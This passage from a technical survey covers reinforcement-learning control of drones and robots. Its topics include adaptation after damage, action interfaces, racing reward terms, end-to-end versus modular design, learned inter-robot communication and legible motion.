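A smaller $\alpha$ means a faster flight. $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the predicted distance from the path at step $k$, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The penalty $\Psi$ is close to zero while the predicted error is well below the threshold and rises steadily above it, so the drone speeds up only while it is predicted to stay near its path. The penalty does not strictly limit the error, and it depends on the learned model being accurate.

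Both systems got the drone's position from motion capture and did their learning on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, so neither could yet learn this way without that equipment in a forest or a collapsed building.

### Damage, unfamiliar conditions and misleading evidence

Propeller damage is a good test because it changes the drone suddenly. Ren and colleagues clipped the tips of their drone's propellers, added a 60-gram load, or did both. The tracking error jumped at first, then dropped sharply after one update, which took about nine seconds to compute. The drone then sped up again, but to a lower top speed than before the damage. *RAPTOR* needed no update when its researchers replaced up to three two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, although every drone in training had four matching propellers. Neither test removed a whole propeller. A quadrotor with only three propellers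 can't hold its heading and at best stays up while spinning, and nine seconds would be far too long to wait for an update.

A policy can stay stable outside its training range but fly less accurately. *RAPTOR*'s training drones could produce thrust of at most 5 times their own weight. On a simulated drone that could produce 12 times its weight, the policy stayed stable but flew at noticeably the wrong height. It tracked the path very well once that drone's thrust was capped at 5 times its weight, so the extra thrust probably caused the error. DATT, however, crashed when the push was twice its training limit. None of these policies gives a warning when conditions fall outside its training range, so engineers need a separate way to detect this.

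Outdated sensor data can also mislead an adaptive policy. When Kumar and colleagues' robot steps from concrete onto ice, most of its half-second history still comes from the concrete for the first quarter of a second. Delayed sensors cause a more persistent error. *RAPTOR*'s policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to infer how strong a drone's motors are. If the velocity reading arrives late, a thrust command appears to have had too little effect, which probably explains why some of the drones bobbed up and down.

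Bad data affects the weights of a policy that is still learning. *Learning on the Fly* lists this as a weakness, because a biased residual model produces a worse policy, which then collects the next data. Updates also take time. In one simulated test, the push reversed every 15 seconds and the policy needed up to two updates, or about ten seconds, to adjust, so it spent much of the flight correcting for the push's previous direction. A two-second gust would be over before the first update.

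### Learning after approval

If engineers test a drone for a month, approve it, and then let it learn in the field, the test results apply only to the old weights. A system that updates every five seconds can produce 720 new, untested policies in an hour. The concern that updates will make a robot worse is realistic, because this happened in experiments by As and colleagues with settings that are common in research. An adaptive policy with fixed weights is easier to test, though testers still have to try it with many different histories and conditions.

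One response is to limit how much the updates can change the policy. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a four-legged Unitree Go2, which made it walk badly, especially backwards. They froze the original policy, which had about 190,000 weights, and trained add-on modules with about 5,600 weights. The modules had no effect at first, and one of them could only multiply each of 128 values inside the network by between 0.5 and 1.5 and shift it by at most 0.5. During training, a program also chose walking commands that kept the robot inside a small rectangle.

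After 30,000 training steps, about ten minutes, the real robot walked backwards at 0.25 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.30. Before training, it had reached 0.10 in shoes and 0.15 barefoot. Nobody had to use the emergency stop. In simulation, the add-on without the bound did no better than the original policy alone, so the bound also helped learning.

But limiting the numbers inside a network does not limit what the robot does, and the other add-on, which rescales the joint commands, has no fixed bound. Tsuruhara and colleagues also dropped the penalties for hard landings and jerky movements during this stage, because keeping them made the robot stand still or walk timidly. Falls still went down from 55 to 6 percent in simulation with four other kinds of footwear. This is an encouraging test result, but the bound does not guarantee it. A safety filter gives more direct protection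 because it checks the commands themselves.

Engineers can also log every version of the weights with the data that produced it, so that after a failure they can restore an earlier version and find out what went wrong. Requiring new weights to pass the original tests before they go on the robot can prevent the first failure. This takes less time than it used to. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains a complete humanoid walking policy in 15 minutes on one graphics card, so a team that had corrected its simulator could retrain the policy and spend most of the night on simulated tests. Tests on the hardware would still take people and time.

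Engineers cannot separately approve each version of a policy if the drone has to adjust within seconds. They would instead have to approve the learning procedure itself, by testing it with many kinds of damage, wind and faulty sensor data. This would take much more testing than approving one policy, and none of the experiments described here did nearly that much.

Even with frozen weights, a policy's old tests don't stay valid forever. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that wear changes a robot's stiffness and the play in its joints, so after a year the approved policy may effectively be running on a different machine. For a robot that can be taken out of service, the sensible compromise is to train it for ten minutes, freeze the new weights and test it again before it goes back to work. Learning during a mission is much harder to justify, unless the drone would otherwise crash.

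## How the policy chooses movements

Before training starts, engineers decide what kind of command the policy will output and what to reward it for. Both decisions affect how the drone flies, even if the simulator is perfect.

The kind of command a policy outputs is called its action interface. Drones commonly use waypoints, velocities, total thrust with rotation rates, or individual motor commands. With each step down this list, the policy takes over more of the flight control from conventional software.

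### From waypoints to motor commands

Suppose a drone has to move left to avoid a post. A waypoint policy outputs a point a few metres to the left. Conventional controllers then convert that point into a velocity, work out the acceleration needed to reach that velocity, tilt the drone to produce it and set the motor speeds. A velocity policy outputs a velocity directly, such as "5 metres per second to the left", and relies on the same controllers for the remaining steps.

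Both commands take effect slowly, because a drone can't accelerate sideways until it has tilted. At 170 degrees a second, tilting by 45 degrees takes about a quarter of a second. Every drone has to tilt, but with these interfaces the policy controls the tilt only indirectly. The controllers do, however, compensate for most errors in the simulated physics. If the real drone is heavier than the simulated one, it falls short of the commanded velocity and the controllers add thrust. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) simulates the drone as a single moving point. On the real drone, an attitude controller handles the rotation that the simulator left out.

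With the third interface, the policy outputs the total thrust of all four propellers and the speed at which the drone should rotate about each axis. A rate controller compares these speeds with gyroscope readings and adjusts individual motors. It does this 500 times a second in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) and 1,000 times a second in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*. The controller doesn't need the drone's position. Together, the controller and motors typically lag by a few hundredths of a second.

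The rate controller compensates for errors that affect rotation, such as a wrong inertia or one weak motor. It usually can't correct the total thrust, because the gyroscope doesn't measure it. This probably explains why SimpleFlight, whose policies use this interface, found that a 30 percent error in inertia hardly mattered but the same error in mass made the flights fail.

A policy that commands the motors directly has no lower-level controller to add delay or hide errors, so it must handle motor lag and differences between motors itself. Bahnam and colleagues ran MonoRace's policy 500 times a second on the flight controller, so a motor command could go from zero to full in 2 milliseconds, though the motor takes longer to change speed.

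Direct motor control matters most when a motor reaches its limit. Suppose a policy commands 90 percent thrust and a roll that needs two motors at 110 percent and two at 70. Because no motor can exceed 100 percent, Swift's rate controller scales all four signals down in proportion, to 100 and about 64. Thrust drops to 82 percent, and the drone falls below its intended path. A policy with direct motor control can choose whether to sacrifice roll or thrust, while one that sends commands to a rate controller can only avoid the problem by keeping a margin between its commands and the motors' limits.

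### What the comparisons found

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained policies to follow set paths using three of these interfaces, with the same network and inputs for each. They tested the policies in an ideal simulator and in one with more realistic aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay that training had not included. The table gives the average distance from the path in centimetres.

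| Interface | Hover, ideal | Hover, realistic | Fastest path, ideal | Fastest path, realistic | Racing path, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 7.0 | 6.7 | 198 | 177 | 201 |
| Thrust and rotation rates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 53 |
| Thrust of each rotor | 1.0 | 11.3 | 9.2 | crashed | not flown |

Changing the simulator hardly affected the velocity policies, but they were about 2 metres off the fastest path in both simulators. The policies that controlled each rotor individually followed that path most accurately under ideal conditions but were the least robust when conditions changed. The team didn't fly the individual-rotor policies on the real drone because its radio link added 60 milliseconds of delay.

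These tests put individual rotor control at a disadvantage. The policies acted only 50 times a second, so each rotor command stayed fixed for 20 milliseconds, and the policies had not trained with the delay. A rate controller running on the drone corrects rotation much sooner.

A year later, in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) removed the radio delay by running the policies on board. One policy commanded the motors, and the other commanded thrust and rotation rates. The second used a rate controller based on incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which measures how the drone's rotation is changing and corrects the motors accordingly. The team measured the controller's response time at about 30 milliseconds. Each policy made five flights of six laps around a small four-gate track.

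In simulation, the motor policy finished in 15.75 seconds and the other policy in 17.14. On the real drone, they averaged 17.35 and 17.40 seconds, a difference much smaller than the variation between flights. The motor policy slowed by 1.6 seconds in the transfer, compared with 0.26 for the other, even though it had the extra help of a residual model in training and measurements of unexpected forces in flight. Its remaining advantage came almost entirely from the first lap, when the drone accelerated from a hover. The simulated times came from two different models, so the 1.39-second lead in simulation partly reflects what each model left out.

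The 2026 evidence doesn't point to one best interface either. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) taught a drone with reversible propellers to get off the ground after landing in any position, even upside down. Their policy commands thrust and rotation rates. In *AcroRL*, a paper on flipping a drone over in place, Rodriguez, Sayag and colleagues (2026) report that direct motor commands did substantially worse in their tests.

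Rodriguez and colleagues returned to higher-level position commands because they expected these to be less sensitive to errors in the model. Their policy shifts the target position that a conventional controller follows and controls when the propellers reverse. It can place the target well beyond the drone's intended position, which makes the controller react more strongly. In simulation, the drone strayed from its position at least 25 percent less than it did with the best optimisation-based method. High-level commands can therefore produce aggressive flight if the policy learns how the controller responds.

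For robot arms, *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) found that commanding the speed of each joint gave the smoothest movement and the best results in picking and pushing. The best interface seems to depend on the robot and on what its lower-level controllers do well.

Swift's policy output thrust and rotation rates, while MonoRace's output motor commands. Both beat human champions, but on different drones and tracks, so their results don't show which interface is better. MonoRace does show that motor control can avoid the failures of 2022. Its policy ran on the flight controller, received the motor speeds as an input and trained with widely varied motors. For a team without all three, thrust and rotation rates look like the safer choice.

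### A racing reward, term by term

Most of MonoRace's reward comes from progress. If $d_k$ is the distance to the next gate at step $k$, the progress term is

$$r_{\text{prog}}=\lambda_{\text{prog}}\,\min\left(d_{k-1}-d_k,\ v_{\max}\Delta t\right)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $v_{\max}$ is the speed cap. A policy can't collect this reward by flying back and forth, because moving away from the gate costs at least as much as coming back earns. On the way to one gate, the terms add up to at most the distance covered. Speed still pays, because the discount makes earlier rewards worth more and a faster drone reaches more gates.

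The cap was 10 metres per second for the cautious M23 and 99 for M17, far above any speed the drone could reach. The weights changed as well:

| Term | M23, cautious | M17, fast | M16, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a crash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight for losing sight of the next gate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Weight for abrupt motor commands | 0 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Change in motor command that costs nothing | no penalty at any size | 30% of full range | 50% of full range |

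The crash penalty was the same for every network, so it doesn't explain why some were more cautious. For M17, the 10-point penalty only cancels the reward for flying 10 metres, which takes half a second at 20 metres per second. A drone that crashes usually loses more by missing all later rewards.

While the next gate is beyond the 60-degree limit, the camera penalty deducts the weight times the angle in radians at each step. For M17, an angle just over the limit costs about

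$$0.05\times 1.05\times 100\approx 5\ \text{points per second}$$

at 100 steps a second, a quarter of what it earns by flying towards the gate at 20 metres per second. The weight probably had to rise with speed because a faster drone travels further on an uncorrected position estimate while the gate is out of view.

The policy needs this penalty because MonoRace's simulator has no camera. Looking away from a gate doesn't make the simulated position estimate any worse, so nothing else in training discourages it. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* similarly sets the camera weight to 0.7 for policies that use images and zero for policies that receive the drone's exact state. But in *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025), a policy flying from camera images learned to turn towards the gates without any such term, because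 the images were its only source of information.

Swift's reward includes a bonus that shrinks as the next gate moves away from the centre of the camera image. Even so, human pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some turns using inertial measurements and features in the surroundings.

The importance of each reward term depends on the task. In Sun and colleagues' racing experiments, progress had a weight of 0.9, while orientation, velocity and rotation had weights of 0.001 or 0.002. For hovering, landing and following a path, removing any of the main terms made the policy worse.

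### Penalising abrupt commands

The Delft team added a penalty for abrupt motor commands after an early policy overheated the motors. Its two fastest networks used different versions of this penalty. M17 receives a small penalty for any change above 30 percent of the full range. M16 can change each command by up to half the range without penalty, but if all four motors jump from zero to full, it loses 0.2 points, about 14 times as much as M17 would. This allows quick corrections while discouraging constant switching between extremes.

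Chen, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of making commands smoother for SimpleFlight. Their preferred one adds a reward that is highest when the current command $u_t$ equals the previous one:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,e^{-\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|}$$

They tested each method on a real Crazyflie following a figure of eight. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
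|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the change between commands | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Penalise the size of commands | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Penalise jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 2.4 | 4.7 | failed |
| Cut off commands above a threshold | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Smooth commands with a filter | failed | failed | failed |

Penalising changes between commands worked best at every speed. Cutting off large commands also removes those the drone needs in a fast turn. A filter mixes each new command with the previous one, and the resulting delay may be why it failed. A penalty lets the policy make a sudden change when the benefit outweighs it, so it can't guarantee that the policy never gives a dangerous command.

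The weight $\lambda$ has to suit the task. At 0.2, some of the fast flights failed, while high values made the drone too sluggish to follow the path well. The team settled on 0.4. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) reports similarly increasing the penalty for changing commands and reducing the reward for removing small tracking errors on real drones. A policy that corrects the last centimetre of error in simulation may be reacting to details that the simulator gets wrong.

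### What the reward leaves out

Swift's reward does not depend on winning. The reward for progress is the same whether the opponent is ahead, is behind or has crashed, and the policy receives no information about the opponent. As a result, Swift took the same risks in every situation.

A policy that can't observe its opponent will sometimes choose badly, however long it trains, because the better choice depends on the opponent. Suppose a fast style of flying finishes in 17.5 seconds but crashes in 20 percent of races, and a careful style finishes in 19 seconds and crashes in 2 percent. If the opponent has already crashed out, the careful style wins 98 percent of the time and the fast style wins 80 percent. If the opponent is going to finish in 18.5 seconds, the fast style still wins 80 percent of the time, but the careful style never wins.

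Changing only the reward would not have fixed this. A bonus for winning or a penalty for colliding with the other drone would have made Swift's training scores depend on an opponent it couldn't detect, so the policy could at best have learned a single compromise between speed and safety.

MonoRace's crash in the four-drone race, where it finished third, also came from missing information. Neither its reward nor its inputs covered other drones, and it was flying more than twice as fast as the slowest ones. Bahnam and colleagues say the main difficulty is detecting and avoiding other drones without adding too much computation. MonoRace did not need this ability in the knockout heats against human pilots, so its winning record there was not evidence that it could fly safely near other drones.

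*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* trains policies by racing them against each other. A policy can learn from this when to take risks and when to keep its distance, but it can use what it learned outside the simulator only if it can still detect the other drones.

### One network or separate modules

Swift and MonoRace are modular. One part of the software estimates where the drone is, and another decides how to fly. In an end-to-end design, a single policy goes from camera images to commands, but the term is used loosely. Ferede and colleagues call their policy end-to-end because it controls the motors directly, though it received the drone's position from motion capture. Sun and colleagues' E2E-Fly has six tasks, four of which use no camera. In the other two, the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image as well as the drone's position, velocity and orientation.

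Sun and colleagues argue that end-to-end policies respond faster and avoid passing errors from one module to the next. MonoRace passes on errors this way because its control network treats the position estimate as perfect. Doing without a separate estimate makes sense for Zhao and colleagues' fallen drone, because its downward-facing sensors are useless when it is upside down and conventional estimators can fail completely during the flip. Their policy instead has a memory and receives a flag for each sensor showing whether its reading is valid. The policy worked on a real drone without further training, including in wind and with extra weight.

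Bahnam and colleagues write that end-to-end vision policies have not yet matched the best modular systems in racing. E2E-Fly's obstacle-racing policy succeeded in every simulated test on three tracks, at over 10 metres per second, and also flew on a real drone in an empty room with virtual obstacles. But its developers compared training algorithms and reward terms, and did not compare end-to-end with modular control. Learning from images is also harder. Romero and colleagues report that PPO struggles with it, and they used an algorithm that first learns a predictive model of the world and then trains the policy inside that model.

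Modular systems make failures easier to trace. After M17's two crashes, the Delft team could compare the recorded accelerometer readings with the accelerations its physical model predicted. The two differed greatly just before one crash. The team also drew the gates on the camera images where the position estimate placed them. The drawn gates lined up with the real ones when the estimate used the model's accelerations, but not when it used the faulty readings. The corrected estimate showed the drone heading straight for the gate. The control network had responded sensibly to a wrong position estimate.

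The repair made the software use predicted accelerations whenever they differed from the measured ones by more than 22 metres per second squared. It did not change the control network. M17 completed two of four flights without the repair and all three flights with it. The sample is small, but the recordings support the explanation.

In a purely end-to-end system, the recording might contain only images and commands. If the drone turned too late, engineers couldn't tell from the recording whether the network had failed to detect the gate or had detected it and chosen a bad turn. They can test possible causes by changing an image and checking how the command changes, as Miao and colleagues did with the visual defects in their scanned track. But they first have to guess what to change.

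*SkyDreamer* (2025) maps a simplified camera image to motor commands. Its developers trained its internal model so that engineers can read out an estimate of the drone's state and physical parameters. After a crash, engineers could check whether the estimated position was wrong. A correct estimate would be less conclusive, because the policy may not have used that information to choose its command.

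## How robots choose what to communicate

MonoRace flew into another drone because it had no way to detect it. Drones in a team can avoid such collisions by radioing their positions to one another. Sending such a message is a communicative action, which is an action a robot takes to give information to another robot or a person. Movements can also be communicative, as when a drone flies to a doorway so that its partner will follow. A drone that swerves round a tree just to avoid it isn't communicating, even if its partner learns from the swerve that the tree is there.

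With a fixed protocol, engineers decide what each radio message contains and means. In one set of tests in *LEARN* (2025), eight quadrotors exchanged their states at a set rate. Even at much lower rates, over 85 percent of flights that required them to swap places succeeded. Messages can also get their meaning through training, in which one robot's network outputs a symbol or a list of numbers and the other robots' networks learn to respond to it. In some systems, engineers fix the contents of the messages and the robots learn when to send them.

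### Adding messages to the decision problem

Suppose two robots on a grid have to meet as quickly as possible but can't see each other. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe such problems by extending the partially observable decision problem to two robots. Each robot has its own movements and observations, but both share one reward. The model adds a set of possible messages, $\Sigma$, and a cost for sending each one, $C_\Sigma$. The set includes a null message that has zero cost, so a robot can choose to stay silent.

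Each robot has one policy for moving and another for sending:

$$a_i=\delta_i^{A}(s,\bar{o}_i,\bar{\sigma}_j),\qquad \sigma_i=\delta_i^{\Sigma}(s,\bar{o}_i o_i,\bar{\sigma}_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is robot $i$'s movement, $\sigma_i$ is its message, $s$ is the state when the robots last exchanged information, $\bar{o}_i$ is what robot $i$ has observed since, and $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is what the other robot has sent since. At each step, a robot moves, makes a new observation $o_i$ and then picks a message.

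Goldman and Zilberstein prove that no code can beat sending the raw observations if the two robots' observations together reveal the whole state and every message carries the same penalty. In the meeting problem, the robots can then exchange coordinates. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, sending one coordinate, or only the distance to a known landmark, may be better. The case for a learned code is therefore strongest when bandwidth is scarce or the observations are large, as camera images are.

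In the worst case, the time needed to compute the best pair of policies grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, with or without messages. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to look for good policies that may not be the best. The model assumes that messages arrive instantly, but real radio messages can be delayed.

### When a message is worth sending

Suppose a message costs 1 point and has a 50 percent chance of saving a searching partner 5 minutes, with each minute worth 1 point. If the radio delivers 80 percent of messages, the message is worth

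$$0.8\times 0.5\times 5=2$$

points on average, so the robot should send it. If the radio delivers only 30 percent, the message is worth 0.75 and the robot should stay silent. The break-even point is 40 percent delivery.

A policy trained in a simulator with a perfect radio learns to send too many messages. In this example, the message is worth 2.5 points in training, so the policy learns to send it. In the field, where only 30 percent of messages arrive, sending it loses the robot a quarter of a point on average. More generally, the policy sends any message with more than a 20 percent chance of helping if it arrives, but at the field delivery rate that chance would need to be above 67 percent.

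The partner also learns to treat silence as "nothing there," which is reliable only with a perfect radio. Suppose a robot reports every target it finds, and it finds one in half of all buildings. If every message arrives, silence means the building is empty. If only 30 percent arrive, silence still leaves a 41 percent chance that the robot found a target and the message was lost, so the partner will often search in the wrong place.

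Messages from different robots also compete for the same radio channel. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (Agarwal, Asija and colleagues, 2025) describes QNet, a policy trained to take this into account. In the experiment, each agent is a stationary Wi-Fi radio that tracks a simulated vehicle by requesting the vehicle's latest position and velocity from a server. Ten times a second, QNet decides whether to send a request. Its training simulator models the whole network as a queue, in which the packet at the front gets through in each time slot with probability $q$. The team used domain randomisation, varying $q$ between 0.05 and 1, and then ran QNet on real Wi-Fi with no further training. The table gives the average tracking error.

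| Radios sharing the network | Always ask | QNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

Asking every time works better than QNet with five radios, but it clogs the network with 30 or more. Neither method works well with 50, probably because each radio also sent a 1,024-byte sensor message ten times a second, whether or not it asked for anything. Fifty radios produce about 4.1 megabits of these messages a second on a channel set to 6 megabits a second. QNet could cut only the replies, which would otherwise add up to another 4.1 megabits a second.

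### How training produces a code

Robots learn a shared code slowly by trial and error alone. If a drone sends a new symbol when it finds a gap in a wall, it earns a reward only if its partner happens to respond correctly. Otherwise, training discourages the symbol before the partner can learn what it means.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by letting the sender learn from the receiver's errors. During training, the sender's output goes straight into the receiver's network as an ordinary number. The program can then calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error, and adjust the sender's weights accordingly. This is possible in a simulator because all the networks run in one program. Once training ends, the robots can exchange only bits, so the message $m$ takes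 two forms:

$$\text{in training: }\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\varepsilon)}}\qquad\qquad \text{in use: } 1 \text{ if } m>0,\text{ otherwise } 0$$

The random noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 2, which the team found essential for good performance. It flips the sign of an output of 1 about 31 percent of the time, but the sign of an output of 6 only about 0.1 percent of the time. Training therefore favors large positive or negative outputs, which keep their meaning when they are converted to bits. The noise does not prepare the robots for late or lost messages.

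Symbols are grounded if they refer to things in the robots' surroundings. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) produced such symbols in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, using a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which could be to get another agent to a particular landmark. The agents had no shared coordinates, but they could broadcast any of 20 symbols for a small penalty. Without symbols, they all headed for the middle of the landmarks. Using symbols raised their average score in new tests from −0.92 to −0.39.

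The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and individual agents. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, because the recipient could set off towards the middle before it received the colour. The symbols had such distinct meanings partly because training included an extra reward for reusing common symbols. When Mordatch and Abbeel removed the symbols but let the agents see one another, the sender would gaze at the landmark or lead the way to it. If the recipient also couldn't see, the sender pushed it there.

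An agent can also learn when to send. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018) introduced IC3Net, which gives each agent a gate $g$ that is 1 when it sends and 0 when it stays silent. Leaving out a learned scaling step, agent $j$ receives

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}g_k h_k$$

where $J$ is the number of agents and $h_k$ is the contents of agent $k$'s memory. According to *When to Communicate* (2026), the gate opens and closes erratically during training because it learns only from the reward. The paper proposes basing the decision on how far the agents' beliefs differ. Learned gates also need a simple comparison. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a gate that opened at random saved as much communication as one earlier learned gate.

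The reward can also make robots communicate too much. In *Reinforcement Learning Driven Multi-Robot Exploration via Explicit Communication and Density-Based Frontier Search* (2024), one reward function led simulated robots to spend more steps communicating than exploring, often while standing still. Policies trained with another reward function communicated less and explored up to 99 percent of the area.

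In a large team, it is impractical for every robot to exchange messages with every other. A graph neural network lets each robot exchange messages only with its neighbours, such as those within radio range. After two rounds of messages, information can reach a neighbour's neighbour, but on real robots each round needs its own radio exchange, which adds delay. Every robot runs the same network regardless of team size, so the policy in *GAMBIT* (2026) can be trained on small teams and then control much larger ones.

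### Testing whether messages matter

Messages can look meaningful without having any effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each could send a message before both chose a move. The messages predicted the sender's own move, with a score of 0.202 on a measure where 0 means no relation. The team then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The score was still 0.198, although the receiver could not have learned anything from the messages.

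Although the messages served no purpose, they were related to the moves because the same network layers produced both. When separate networks produced the messages and moves, the score dropped to 0.028. The receivers did not need the messages, because they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the game's payoffs, which both agents could see.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, when a message is related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, when it changes what the receiver does. To test for listening, they give the receiver each possible message in turn, keeping its observation fixed, and measure how much its choice of action changes. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89 percent of cases in the smallest games and 99.9 percent in the largest.

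Switching off the radio is a less reliable way to test whether the messages are useful. A network trained with messages may fail when it receives only zeros because that input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained no useful information. It is fairer to train a second team without a radio, or to replace a message with a real one from a different situation.

### Teams of real robots

Most of the evidence on robot communication still comes from simulation, and hardware experiments usually involve only a few robots. *EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more thorough hardware experiments, in which three two-armed wheeled robots sorted laundry, loaded a box onto a cart and handled a flexible wire harness, with 30 trials per task for each method. The robots' policies learned by imitation, from recordings of people working together and from robots under human control.

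| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 42.2% |
| Plain messages | 50.0% |
| Full method | 72.2% |
| Full method, 30% of messages lost and 100 milliseconds of added delay | 66.7% |

Robots succeeded in 45 of 90 trials with plain messages, compared with 38 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The full method did much better, but besides changing the messages, it gave each robot a structured summary of where its partners and the shared object were, based partly on the robot's own sensors. The 30-point difference between the top and bottom methods therefore doesn't measure the value of communication alone.

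The full method gives less weight to messages that are old, uncertain or from a weak link. Success fell to 45.6 percent when a simple valid-or-invalid check replaced these weights. Training also included simulated message delays and losses, which probably helped the robots handle poor radio communication. Each robot sent only about 11.8 kilobytes a second.

Experiments with vehicles give more direct support for simulating the radio's delay. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), policies trained with realistic message delays had no collisions on the hardware. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation had more collisions as the researchers added obstacles. Without communication, the vehicles took longer and occasionally collided.

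Delay matters because messages are out of date by the time they arrive. A drone flying at 5 metres per second moves a metre during a 200-millisecond delay, so the position it reported is wrong by that distance. Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026), in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, report that their system tolerates delays of that length. Its graph neural network only suggests intermediate goals, and a conventional controller on each quadrotor handles the flying and collision avoidance. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) instead adds a program that estimates the sender's current state from its old messages. This works with already trained policies, though the tests used only simulated benchmarks.

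Some real-robot demonstrations avoid the radio problem. *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (2025) tested message loss in simulation, where its team won more than 73 percent of contests when less than 10 percent of messages were lost. In the real-robot tests, a ground station controlled the robots and received every robot's position from motion capture. In *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025), two small drones chased a third using a policy trained in simulation, and one continued the chase after the experimenters disabled the other. The policy received the state of all the drones, so this tested coordination more than communication.

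Simulated teams are often larger. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) simulates up to 100 robots and drops up to 60 percent of their messages. In *Simulation-Informed Diffusion for Decentralized Multi-robot Motion Planning* (2026), removing communication from nine robots reduced the success rate from 84–100 percent to 48–76 percent, depending on the map. The robots needed messages mainly to avoid blocking one another in narrow places.

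Losing many messages can do less harm than receiving none. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four agents reliably reached their goals without collisions when they had no communication 75 percent of the time, but did worse at 95 percent. If a robot sends ten messages a second and the radio loses 75 percent of them at random, one arrives every 0.4 seconds on average, compared with every 2 seconds at 95 percent.

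Real robots often lose messages for long stretches, for example when a drone flies behind a building. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) partly models this by letting simulated drones exchange messages only while the signal between them is strong enough, so a drone's movements also determine whether it can communicate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) points out that much of the research deals with limited bandwidth, although unreliable links are the more common problem in practice.

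### Signals to people

Suppose a robot arm reaches straight for one of two cups that stand side by side. Someone watching can't tell which cup it will pick up until late in the movement. If the arm first curves outwards on the side of the right cup, the target is clear much sooner. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the straight path predictable, because it is what people expect if they already know the target. The curved path is legible, because it reveals the target to people who don't. The paper gives a formula for legibility:

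$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{[0\to t]})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

$P$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the true target $g^*$ after watching the path $\xi$ up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to the early part. For example, four moments might have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for the straight path, its legibility is 0.59. If they are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 for the curved path, its legibility is 0.85.

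The detour takes time and energy, as sending a radio message does. A large detour can also confuse people, because the motion no longer matches what they expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification if movement alone can't resolve the ambiguity. Earlier studies summarised in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that legible motion can make people feel safer and trust the robot more. That trust may be misplaced, since a robot can make its goal obvious and still fail at the task.

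Lights, text and speech can convey things that movement can't, such as a low battery. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) distinguishes between whether people interpret such a signal correctly and whether they find it easy to understand without instruction. Signals can also contradict each other. If a route planner controls the indicator light and a learned policy controls the motors, the light may signal a left turn while the robot swerves right around an obstacle. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) uses body movement, lights, text and sound to investigate how such conflicts affect people's predictions and trust.

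### Giving a team orders in ordinary language

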